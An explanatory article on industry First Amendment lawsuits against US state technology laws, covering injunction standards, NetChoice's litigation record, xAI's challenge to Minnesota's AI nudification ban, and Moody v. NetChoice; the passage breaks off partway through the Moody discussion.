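# Constitutional and First Amendment lawsuits against technology regulation

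## How a lawsuit stops a law before it takes effect

In First Amendment lawsuits against technology regulation, companies or their trade groups ask a court to stop a government from enforcing a law, arguing that it abridges freedom of speech. The First Amendment to the United States Constitution originally limited only the federal government, but the Fourteenth Amendment extended those limits to state and local governments. Since 2021, state legislatures have passed laws on social media moderation, minors' accounts, election deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of candidates), warning labels and artificial intelligence. The industry has challenged many of these laws in federal court.

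Plaintiffs usually sue before the state has fined anyone, shortly before or after the law takes effect. They ask the judge for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement of the law while the court decides the case. If the law takes effect within days, they may first ask for a temporary restraining order, a similar emergency order that lasts days or weeks. According to Tech Policy Press's *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin* (2023), the trade group NetChoice sued Arkansas on June 29, 2023 over a law that made large social media sites verify their users' ages, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction on August 31, the day before the law was to take effect. Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues Ohio Over Its Social Media Law* (2024) reported that NetChoice had a restraining order in Ohio by January 9, 2024, almost as soon as it had sued. A permanent injunction comes only with a final judgment,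 sometimes years later.

These cases begin in a federal district court, which is a trial court. Appeals go to one of the regional circuit courts (the Ninth Circuit covers California, the Fifth covers Texas and Mississippi) and from there to the Supreme Court, if it agrees to hear them.

### The parties

The most frequent plaintiff is NetChoice, founded in 2001. Its members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Netflix and X. It is small for the work it does. Pluribus News reported in *The tech group challenging state efforts to protect kids online* that it had nine full-time staff and revenue of $34 million in 2022. Its first suit, in 2009, challenged a Maine law on young people's data, which Maine later repealed. In 2016 it fought several states over sales tax on online purchases. It set up a litigation center in March 2023 and has since sued mainly on free speech grounds.

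State officials of both parties have criticized the trade group NetChoice. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has accused it of a "burn-it-all strategy," and Jordan Teuscher, a Republican legislator in Utah, told Pluribus News that its member companies play good cop with lawmakers while the group plays bad cop in court. Carl Szabo, NetChoice's general counsel, replied that the group warns legislators about constitutional problems first and sues as a last resort, and that member companies neither sit on its board nor vote on its positions.

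The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an older trade group, has joined NetChoice in the suits against Texas and Florida. Companies also sue on their own. X and the video site Rumble challenged a California law on political deepfakes, and NetChoice only filed a supporting brief. Users sometimes bring a parallel case. The caption of the Fifth Circuit's *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026) lists a Texas student organization and a minor alongside the two trade groups.

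The defendant is nearly always a state attorney general. States are largely immune from suit in federal court, so plaintiffs sue the official who would enforce the law. An injunction, if granted, forbids that official to enforce the law but does not repeal it. It may protect only some companies. In June 2025, a Mississippi judge stopped enforcement against eight NetChoice members, including Meta, according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction To NetChoice In Dispute Over Social Media Moderation Law* (2025).

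### The four factors

The modern statement of the test comes from a case about whales and submarines. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar exercises off southern California, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) set out what a plaintiff must establish to get a preliminary injunction:

1. The plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning likely to win the case in the end.
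2. Without the order, the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which a later judgment or payment cannot make good.
3. The balance of equities, that is, of the hardships on each side, tips in the plaintiff's favor.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had required the environmental groups to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court found that too lenient and required a likelihood. It also called a preliminary injunction "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right." The Navy won on the third and fourth factors alone, because the Court found that the Navy's need to train crews against quiet submarines plainly outweighed the harm to the groups' interest in studying and watching marine mammals. The Court ruled without deciding whether the groups were likely to win their case, which means a challenger with a good legal argument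 can still be denied an injunction.

In speech cases, courts very often find the injury irreparable, and the reason goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Elrod v. Burns* (1976). The sheriff's office in Cook County, Illinois, had fired or threatened to fire employees because they did not belong to the Democratic Party. The trial judge refused an injunction because the employees had not adequately shown irreparable injury, which is understandable, since a court can order back pay for a lost job. But the Supreme Court sided with the employees. The plurality (the largest group of justices on the winning side, though not a majority of the Court) wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly "unquestionably constitutes irreparable injury." Speech plaintiffs have quoted that line ever since.

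In 2012 the Eighth Circuit heard from a religious club whose meetings had shrunk from 47 pupils to 5. The court thought the lost attendance was enough to prove irreparable harm, but added that a high likelihood of success on a First Amendment claim would probably show such harm by itself. On that reasoning, a plaintiff who establishes the first factor, likely success, has generally established the second, irreparable harm. The other two factors tend to follow, because a judge who thinks a law probably violates the Constitution will seldom find that the public gains from its enforcement or that the state loses much by waiting. The District Court of the Virgin Islands did point out, in *Olmeda v. Schneider* (1995), that asserting First Amendment rights does not automatically establish irreparable injury. Still, in most of these cases the lawyers concentrate on whether the law is likely to be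 struck down.

### Levels of scrutiny

Courts have several tests for whether a law is constitutional. They differ greatly in strictness, and the judge's choice of test can nearly decide the case.

| Test | Laws it covers | What the law must satisfy | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest | Few laws pass |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws that burden speech | Advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary | Varies with the evidence |
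| *Central Hudson* test | Limits on commercial speech, such as advertising | A form of intermediate scrutiny | Varies |
| *Zauderer* review | Compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a state interest, without undue burden | Many laws pass |
| Rational basis review | Laws that regulate conduct and not speech | A rational link to a legitimate interest | Nearly all laws pass |

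A content-based law is one that applies to speech because of its subject or message. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). It concerned a small Arizona church that had no building and put up signs each Saturday to tell people where Sunday's service would be. The town of Gilbert, which cited the church twice over its signs, set different rules for signs depending on their subject. An "ideological" sign could measure up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A political sign could be even larger on some land, but could be displayed only around an election. A sign giving directions to a church service or other nonprofit event was limited to six square feet, and could be up only from 12 hours before the event until an hour after it.

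The U.S. Supreme Court held that the town's sign code was content-based on its face because an official had to read a sign to know which rule applied. The town's motives did not matter. The code was content-based even though the town had taken no side on any issue, because singling out a whole topic is enough. The Court also treated two less obvious kinds of law as content-based: laws that define speech by its function or purpose, and laws that look neutral but that the government either cannot justify without referring to what the speech says or adopted because it disagreed with the message. A law that favors some speakers over others also gets strict scrutiny if that preference reflects a preference about content. This rule about speakers matters a good deal for technology laws, which often cover some kinds of website and exempt others.

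A content-based law is presumptively unconstitutional, and the government has to prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The town of Gilbert could not prove this. Even if beauty and traffic safety were compelling interests, other signs cluttered the roadside just as much, and the town had not shown that directions to a church endangered drivers more than political posters did. A finding that a law is content-based therefore usually leads to strict scrutiny, which makes the challenger likely to succeed. Under *Elrod*, likely success usually establishes irreparable harm as well, and the court then grants the injunction.

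Some justices objected to applying strict scrutiny automatically to content-based laws. Stephen Breyer wanted to treat content discrimination as a "rule of thumb" rather than an automatic trigger, and Elena Kagan would have kept strict scrutiny for laws that carry a danger of an illegitimate purpose, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*. Both worried about the effect on ordinary regulation. A legislature that writes a narrow law aimed at one specific harm has some reason to share that worry, because the more precisely the law describes the speech it targets, the more plainly it is content-based.

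Courts are even more suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule that forbids speech in advance or requires permission for it, as the licensing of printing presses once did. A penalty after publication lets the public hear the speech first, whereas a licensing official can suppress it by delaying a decision. Some permit rules are valid. A city may require permits for parades, for example, if the rule applies regardless of the message and leaves officials little discretion. A court order that forbids a newspaper to print a story is also a classic prior restraint, but the injunctions in suits against technology laws are not, because they restrain the state rather than the speaker.

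### Appeals and stays

Either side can immediately appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction. Because the appeal may take many months, a state that has lost often also asks for a stay, an order that suspends the injunction in the meantime. The appeals court weighs nearly the same four factors as the trial judge, but the state is now the party making the request. The court can rule within days, sometimes in an order of a few lines. If it grants the stay, the attorney general can enforce the law while the appeal continues.

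A higher court can quickly suspend an injunction, as happened with Mississippi's age-verification law. A trial judge blocked the law in 2024 and again, for the eight NetChoice members, on June 18, 2025. Within a month the Fifth Circuit stayed the second injunction. In mid-August the Supreme Court declined to step in, so the state could enforce what Bloomberg Law, in *Ups and Downs for Child Online Privacy Patchwork YTD* (2025), called the "twice-blocked law." In an opinion quoted by NetChoice (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was "likely unconstitutional" and that NetChoice would likely win. He still agreed to leave the stay in place because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it. He applied *Winter* without the shortcut from *Elrod*, so showing a likely win on the merits was not enough to satisfy the other factors.

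A preliminary injunction is also only a prediction. The judge decides who will probably win, mostly from written statements and before the two sides have exchanged evidence. In the case over California's law on the design of online services for children, the trial court had held that the law was content-based because it covered services "likely to be accessed by children." In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit disagreed, at least on the showing NetChoice had made, and threw out most of the injunction, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court voids most of injunction against California children's online safety* (2026). On the requirement that platforms estimate users' ages, the panel said it could not find a violation "on the record before us," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). NetChoice may build a better record and try again.

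A court can also wrongly predict that a challenger will lose. The trial court in *Reed* refused the church a preliminary injunction, but the church won in the Supreme Court in 2015, eight years after the litigation began. The wait for a final ruling can last years. A Florida judge blocked that state's 2021 law on content moderation before it took effect. Five years later the same judge was still preparing the case for trial, according to Masnick and Gellis in *Ccia stories*, partly because the Supreme Court had faulted the plaintiffs' use of a facial challenge (a claim that a law is invalid across its applications, not only as applied to the plaintiff).

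### NetChoice's record

The most quoted figure on how often these suits succeed comes from Pluribus News, which counted ten NetChoice suits against new state laws since 2021 and found that district courts had granted injunctions in nine of them. LexisNexis repeated the numbers in *NetChoice's Leadership of Tech's Legal Fights with States* (September 17, 2024).

The nine-out-of-ten figure counts only first rulings. It also counts partial wins, including one of the Texas cases, in which the judge blocked only part of the law. And because NetChoice chooses which laws to challenge, the figure doesn't show how likely a court is to block a randomly chosen law. On appeal, Mississippi and California have since regained much of what they had lost to NetChoice by that date, and Ohio has regained even more. A trial court permanently struck down Ohio's law in April 2025, but the Sixth Circuit reversed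 in June 2026, holding over one judge's dissent that the law survived even strict scrutiny. Masnick and Gellis attack that ruling at length in *Netchoice stories*.

In its review of 2025, NetChoice reported ten new cases, several preliminary injunctions and four permanent ones, in Arkansas, Ohio, Louisiana and Maryland. The Ohio injunction no longer stands. NetChoice also acknowledged setbacks in three appeals courts. It sued in South Carolina in February 2026, four days after the state's law took effect, and as of June no court had entered an injunction (Loeb & Loeb, 2026). After the California ruling, EPIC, a privacy group that usually sides with the states in these cases, counted a "fourth appellate rebuke" for NetChoice. Eric Goldman, a law professor who fiercely opposes such laws, had already seen a similar trend and complained that too many courts were letting them stand. His *Too Many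 Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025) reviews challenges to a dozen. In late August 2026, however, a federal appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block a Tennessee law on minors' accounts (MediaPost, *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says*, 2026).

None of this has slowed NetChoice's filing of lawsuits. By its own count, it had 19 active suits in 12 states in mid-2025, and it later gave a figure of 25. When *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a case over warning labels on November 13, 2026, the group's own website listed 27 suits by name, 25 of them against a state attorney general. The list gives no tally of wins and omits at least one case, the successful challenge to a speech restriction in Maryland's digital advertising tax. By November 25 the list was out of date, as *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over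 kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) was reporting a suit against Vermont and another against New York.

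## Who sues, when, and on what grounds

A plaintiff has standing to sue in federal court only if it can show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a favorable ruling would probably remedy. This is harder for a company that sues before the state has enforced the law, because nothing has happened to it yet.

In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a plaintiff may sue before a law is enforced if it intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the statute arguably forbids, and if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. In 2010 an anti-abortion group planned a billboard in Ohio accusing a congressman, Steve Driehaus, of having voted for taxpayer-funded abortion. Ohio made it a crime to tell certain lies about a candidate. The billboard's owner backed out after a threat of legal action, Driehaus complained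 to the state elections commission, and a commission panel found probable cause. Driehaus dropped the complaint after losing the election, and the lower courts dismissed the group's federal suit because they saw no continuing threat. The Supreme Court revived the suit and did not require the group to admit that it planned to lie.

Technology companies usually pass this test easily. Their products already do what the new law restricts, and an attorney general seldom promises not to enforce a new law. A firm promise could remove the threat of enforcement and end the case.

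### Suing for members and for users

NetChoice runs no social network, so its standing to sue depends on member companies that do. Under *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), an association may sue for its members if at least one member could have sued alone, if the suit fits the association's purpose, and if neither the claim nor the relief requires individual members to take part. NetChoice normally meets the first condition with sworn statements from member companies about what the law would cost them.

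The condition about individual participation is harder to meet. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice could not bring an as-applied challenge (a claim that a law is invalid in its application to a particular plaintiff or activity) to California's limits on personalized feeds for minors. Whether a feed expresses anything depends on how each company's algorithm works, so the companies themselves had to supply the facts. Meta and TikTok then sued in their own names. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) rejected their requests to block the limits while the cases proceeded on August 5. Without a trade association suing on its behalf, a company also has to explain its own product to the court and take the bad press for fighting a child-safety law.

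Platforms often argue that a law violates their users' rights as well as their own. Courts ordinarily let parties assert only their own rights, but they relax the rule in some speech cases. In 1988, for instance, the Supreme Court let booksellers assert their customers' right to read. In the Sixth Circuit's June 2026 ruling for Ohio, however, Judge Eric Clay wrote that NetChoice was not the right party to litigate the rights of child users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio’s Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026). Clay wrote the lead opinion, and the other judge who voted to reverse wrote separately. Still, Clay's opinion gives challengers a good reason to include a student group and a minor as plaintiffs, as those in Texas did.

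### Whom an injunction protects

In *Trump v. CASA*, decided on June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court limited the relief any of these plaintiffs can win. The case arose from President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, which several district judges had blocked for everyone in the country. The Court held 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress gave federal courts in 1789. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if other people benefit incidentally, but may not broaden an injunction to protect them.

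The *CASA* holding concerns the courts' own powers, so it also covers orders against state officials. It changed little for NetChoice's members, because some judges had already limited their injunctions to members. One such order, in Mississippi, protected eight members and came nine days before *CASA*. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026), the Sixth Circuit relied on an older precedent when it told a Tennessee judge that any relief must fit NetChoice's particular injury.

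Companies that neither sue nor belong to the group that sues are left without the injunction's protection. They can join the group, file their own case or try to bring a class action, which *CASA* left available. They can also wait for an appeals court to rule. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, but a published appellate decision binds every federal trial judge in the circuit, so a state that has lost on appeal gains little by enforcing the same law against another company there.

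An injunction against the attorney general also does not stop private lawsuits. Texas let only private citizens, not state officials, enforce its 2021 abortion law, and the Supreme Court held in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* that the clinics could not get an injunction against the attorney general or the state's judges. Many technology laws allow both state and private enforcement, so a company that wins an injunction against the attorney general may still have to raise the First Amendment as a defense in each private damages suit.

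### A late suit: xAI v. Ellison

Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification," HF 1606, has both kinds of enforcement, and the suit against it shows what a company risks by filing late. The law concerns tools that undress people in photographs. Three women testified for it before a House committee in February 2026. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a man all three had known and trusted had made such images of them. One testified that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women.

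Earlier laws mostly punish the people who make or share these images, while Minnesota's law targets those who provide the tools (ABC News, *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology*, 2026). It forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a picture of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate part that the original did not show. Penalties run up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. Liability is strict, so a company can owe the penalty even if it neither knew of the image nor wanted it made (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). Legislators passed the bill by a combined 197 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on May 7, 2026.

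xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the image tool Grok Imagine, sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27. The law was to take effect on August 1. On July 29 the company asked for a temporary restraining order, and on July 31 Judge Donovan Frank refused it in a two-page order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). Frank noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the signing, and wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate." Frank had asked the two sides to agree on some way to hold things steady until a normal hearing. They could not, so the judge set a fast one for August 19.

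The state argued in its brief that xAI had sued late, and pointed to three suits against another Minnesota law, a ban on prediction markets that was due to take effect on the same day as the law xAI challenged. Those plaintiffs filed between May 19 and June 3, which left time for full argument, and the court ruled on July 27, the day xAI sued.

On September 4 Frank denied the preliminary injunction too, reasoning that xAI would have moved faster if it had really feared irreparable harm. Frank also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State," as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The ruling does not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

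Frank had recent Eighth Circuit precedent. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the court upheld the denial of an injunction to a state legislator who had waited 16 months to seek one against Minnesota's election-deepfake law. Later that year, in *Maixner v. Eidsness*, the court reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from a likely First Amendment violation. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quoted its holding that "a separate inquiry into irreparable harm is required." Plaintiffs in the Eighth Circuit therefore can no longer obtain an injunction by showing likely success and relying on *Elrod* to establish irreparable harm.

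Mike Masnick, a critic of both Musk and nudification apps, found the reasoning odd. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), he pointed out that challengers often sue on the eve of a law's effective date, and that a $500,000 penalty for a single edited picture is a fairly immediate threat to a company. TechSpot reported xAI's calculation that 100,000 such images would cost it $50 billion. But Masnick also thought it looked weak that xAI had warned of big changes to Grok if the law took effect and then announced none. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the tool had changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. Delay seems a better measure of urgency than of harm, since the penalty is the same size whether the company sues in May or in July.

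### xAI's overbreadth argument and the state's reply

xAI did not defend nonconsensual nudes. It conceded that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing them. Its claim was overbreadth, which allows a plaintiff to attack a law on its face because the law restricts a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately forbid. Under this doctrine, a plaintiff can rely on the law's effect on other people.

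xAI argued that the law defines "intimate part" so broadly that it covers parts of the body people routinely show in public. Its complaint said the ban would catch pictures of shirtless men and ordinary swimwear, as well as an AI image of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The law has no exception for art, news, medicine or satire. It applies even when the person in the picture agreed to the edit or made it, and it has no safe harbor for a company that tries in good faith to prevent violations. xAI added that Minnesota could rely on narrower laws, including its own deepfake statute and the federal Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent.

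Minnesota first argued that xAI could not make a First Amendment argument. The state's lawyers wrote that Grok Imagine is a tool and that supplying a tool is conduct, so the company had no speech of its own at stake. They added that xAI could not speak for its users either, because it forbids them to nudify real people, suspends those who do and has sued some of them. This second point conflates two groups of users. xAI bans people who make fake nudes, but it invoked the rights of people who want to make a satirical picture or edit a photo of themselves at the beach, and its interests on this look much the same as theirs.

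On the merits, the state argued that the law is content-neutral and would survive even strict scrutiny. It said the ban does not threaten satire because it covers only images realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. Consenting adults can still take nude photographs with a camera, it said, and artists can still use Photoshop, since the law exempts work that takes substantial human skill. It also argued that laws that punish distribution act too late, because the injury occurs when the tool makes the image. xAI had told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. The state's best point was that xAI gave no comparable count of the lawful images the ban would suppress, because an overbreadth claim depends on that comparison.

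The state also conceded in its brief that the ban applies when someone uses AI to put a fully clothed person into a Speedo, arguing that people should choose how much of themselves to show. That position on dignity may be reasonable, but the concession supports xAI's complaint that the law is broader than its purpose, because such an image is very different from child abuse imagery. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota seems to have reached a similar view. It had backed an early version of the bill, but said after xAI sued that the final text did not strike the right balance, according to Techdirt.

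### The appeal

xAI appealed on the day it lost. It first asked Frank to suspend enforcement during the appeal and the judge refused, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*. The company then went to the Eighth Circuit, where it disputed the finding of delay. On October 2 the appeals court granted the injunction. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) described the order as a single sentence without reasons.

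So nobody outside the court knows whether the judges disagreed with Frank about the delay, the harm or xAI's chances of winning. Because it filed late, xAI spent two months exposed to a law with enormous penalties, but the delay didn't lose it the case. A state that relies on delay alone now has reason to worry. xAI's original motion asked the court to stop enforcement only "against xAI," so other makers of image tools cannot assume that the October order protects them.

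### The Tennessee ruling

One week before Frank's September decision, the Sixth Circuit had taken a much more generous view of harm. Tennessee requires social media companies to verify the ages of new account holders and to get a parent's consent for minors. NetChoice sued on October 3, 2024, three months before the law took effect. The first judge stepped aside, and the new one did not rule until June 2025, denying a preliminary injunction after finding the threatened harm neither imminent nor certain. According to NetChoice, Tennessee had not yet enforced the law against any of its members.

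The Sixth Circuit vacated that decision 2–1 on August 28, 2026. It held that harm must be likely and immediate but need not have begun, especially when the injury is people keeping quiet for fear of punishment. The attorney general's powers under the law and his statements during the case made the threat real enough.

The court also treated compliance costs as irreparable harm, because a company normally cannot recover from the state what it spends obeying an invalid law. Two NetChoice members, the neighborhood network Nextdoor and the small blogging site Dreamwidth, had described such costs. The judges acknowledged that the Second, Third and Seventh Circuits disagree because, in their view, every new regulation costs something. Minnesota's lawyers made a related argument, that xAI's losses were "readily compensable with damages." That argument is hard to reconcile with the states' immunity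 from damages suits in federal court. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, also treated unrecoverable economic loss as irreparable in a 1996 telephone case, *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC*.

The two courts also differ on how much of the injunction analysis a judge may skip. The Sixth Circuit balances the four factors and lets a judge stop if the plaintiff shows no irreparable harm. But it said that the loss of First Amendment freedoms is irreparable only if the plaintiff is actually losing them, which depends on the merits. A judge who follows that reasoning would find it difficult to reject a claimed speech injury, as Frank did, without asking whether the law is valid.

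NetChoice won another chance to argue its case when the appeals court sent it back for the trial judge to weigh the other factors. The appeals court did not decide whether Tennessee's law is constitutional. Suing early protects a plaintiff from the charge of delay, but the courts can still be slow. The law had been in force for almost 20 months when the appeals court ruled.

### Grounds other than speech

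xAI's Minnesota complaint relied on the First Amendment alone. Many plaintiffs plead more, because a speech claim can collapse if the judge decides that the law regulates conduct.

Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, shields online services from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. To rely on it, a company must show that it runs an online service, that the state law would hold it liable as a publisher, and that somebody else supplied the content. If it does, Section 230 overrides the state law however compelling the state's interest, and the court applies no level of scrutiny. Section 230 also protects companies from private damages suits, which an injunction against an attorney general does not stop. X, Elon Musk's social network, which hosts what other people post, pleaded that Section 230 overrides Minnesota's election-deepfake law, according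 to Freespoke's *Elon Musk's X Sues Minnesota Over Political 'Deepfakes' Ban*. A company that runs an image generator has a weaker claim, because Section 230 does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content. The statute's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces.

A vagueness claim comes from the guarantee of due process. The plaintiff must show that ordinary people cannot tell what the law forbids, or that it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. Courts demand more clarity when a law touches speech and less when its penalties are civil. A court can void a law for vagueness even if the law has nothing to do with expression and would be valid in clearer words. The legislature can then fix the wording and pass it again. Ohio's law on minors' accounts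 shows how much imprecision a court may accept. It covers sites that children are "reasonably anticipated" to visit, lists 11 factors for identifying them, and exempts some comment sections of any "established and widely recognized media outlet." The Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) upheld it against both vagueness and speech claims. Judge Alice Batchelder remarked that a statute is not vague merely because it is broad, as quoted in CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*.

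The dormant Commerce Clause is a limit on state law that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate trade. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state business, and even an evenhanded law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Technology companies favor this argument because they tend to build one product for the whole country, so the strictest state can set the rule for everyone. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made the argument much harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, and nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. The producers argued that they would have to change how they raise pigs nationwide. All nine justices rejected the idea that such effects in other states make a law almost automatically invalid, and five also found that the producers'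 claim about burdens failed.

Six justices in *Ross* preserved the balancing test, and the Court left room to challenge state laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. A dormant Commerce Clause claim is attractive to developers because it applies to rules that burden no speech, such as a safety test or a licensing requirement. A successful claim can limit a law to conduct with some connection to the state. Congress can defeat the claim by authorizing the states to regulate, but it cannot authorize them to violate the First Amendment.

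A company that must disclose how its product works may also claim a taking under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) held that trade secrets can be property. The company has to show that the information is secret and valuable, that disclosure would destroy its value, and that it had good reason to expect confidentiality. That expectation decided much of *Monsanto*, which concerned data submitted to get pesticides approved. The government had promised secrecy for data filed between 1972 and 1978, so publishing it could be a taking. Publishing later data was not a taking, because the statute had warned that disclosure was possible and Monsanto had chosen to file anyway. A court may reject a claim from an AI developer for the same reason if the developer launches a product after a disclosure law has passed.

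Tobacco companies won on a takings claim in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that would have exposed the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A takings claim is useful where a speech claim is weak, because a factual disclosure can pass *Zauderer* review and still reveal a valuable secret. *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (Brittain, 2026) reports that xAI made both speech and trade-secret claims against a California law on training data and failed to get a preliminary injunction. The normal remedy for a taking is compensation, which a company cannot get through a speech claim against an attorney general. A company that wants money from the state itself will usually have to sue in state court, and the secret may already be public by then.

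## Challenging a whole statute: Moody v. NetChoice and its aftermath

Whatever grounds a plaintiff pleads, it also has to decide how much of a law to attack. NetChoice and CCIA used to bring facial challenges, which attack the whole law at once. They argued about what the law would do to the biggest social networks and left its other applications mostly unexplored. In July 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Moody v. NetChoice* that this was not enough. The decision gave the companies most of what they wanted on free speech but sent both of their cases back to the lower courts.

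### The Florida and Texas laws

In 2021 Florida and Texas each passed a law to stop large platforms from removing or hiding posts they disliked. Officials in both states thought the platforms were biased against conservatives.

Florida's law, SB 7072, defined "social media platform" to include search engines and nearly any other service through which many users reach a server, if the company had more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) notes that the law applied well beyond the social networks that dominated the litigation. Platforms could not push down posts by or about political candidates, or ban a candidate for more than two weeks. ITPro's *Judge blocks Florida's social media law* puts the penalty for such a ban at up to $250,000 a day. Platforms also had to apply their standards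 consistently, wait at least 30 days between rule changes, and explain to users why they had removed their posts. The original version exempted companies that owned theme parks, which spared Disney.

The Texas law, HB 20, covered fewer companies. It applied to public sites and apps that served primarily to let users post things for one another and had more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. It exempted email and sites made up mainly of news, sports or entertainment that the company selects. Its central rule forbade platforms to "censor" users because of their viewpoint, which included demoting a post or cutting off the money it earned. Platforms also had to notify users whose posts they removed and hear their appeals.

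Judge Robert Hinkle blocked most of Florida's law on June 30, 2021, the day before it was to take effect. At a hearing that month, Hinkle said he would not ask the state's lawyer whether he had "ever dealt with a statute that's more poorly drafted," according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press article *Florida's 'deplatforming' statute suffers early setback in federal court*.

In Texas, Judge Robert Pitman blocked HB 20 on December 1, 2021. Before the ruling, the state had asked for discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony. The plaintiffs said the case needed no more facts, and Pitman limited discovery to thirty days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*. The quick ruling helped the companies at the time, but the sparse factual record hurt them later.

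Both states appealed. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, largely upheld Hinkle's injunction. It went through the law one provision at a time. Hinkle summarized the results four years later in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026):

| Florida provision | Eleventh Circuit's view in 2022 |
|---|---|
| No banning of candidates | Likely invalid |
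| Publish the platform's standards | Likely valid |
| Apply the standards consistently | Likely invalid |
| Change the rules at most every 30 days | Likely invalid |
| Tell users about rule changes | Likely valid |
| Explain each removal to the user | Likely invalid |
| Disclose view counts | Likely valid |
| Let users opt out of ranking, and remind them yearly | Likely invalid |
| Special treatment for posts by or about candidates | Likely invalid |
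| Special treatment for journalistic enterprises | Likely invalid |

The Fifth Circuit disagreed on nearly everything. It had already suspended the Texas injunction in May 2022 without giving reasons, and the Supreme Court had restored the injunction within three weeks. In September 2022 the Fifth Circuit reversed Pitman. It held that moderating content is "not speech" and compared the platforms to conduits for other people's messages. It added that even if moderation were speech, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas.

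The two courts also disagreed about requiring platforms to explain removals. The Eleventh Circuit thought this unworkable for platforms that make millions of such decisions a day, while the Fifth Circuit thought they could simply expand their existing complaint systems. The Fifth Circuit paused its ruling while the companies asked the Supreme Court to review it, so HB 20 stayed on hold.

### How to judge a facial challenge

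The Supreme Court took both cases to settle this disagreement but decided them on a point that, as Justice Elena Kagan observed in the majority opinion, nobody had paid much attention to.

In most areas of law, a plaintiff who brings a facial challenge must show that the statute has no valid applications, or at least no plainly legitimate sweep. Under the First Amendment, the plaintiff need only show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, as in xAI's overbreadth claim. All nine justices agreed that neither appeals court had made that comparison. Those courts and the parties had treated the laws as if they regulated only feeds like Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. But at the Supreme Court's hearing it became clear that the laws might also apply to private messages, online marketplaces, payment services and ride-sharing apps.

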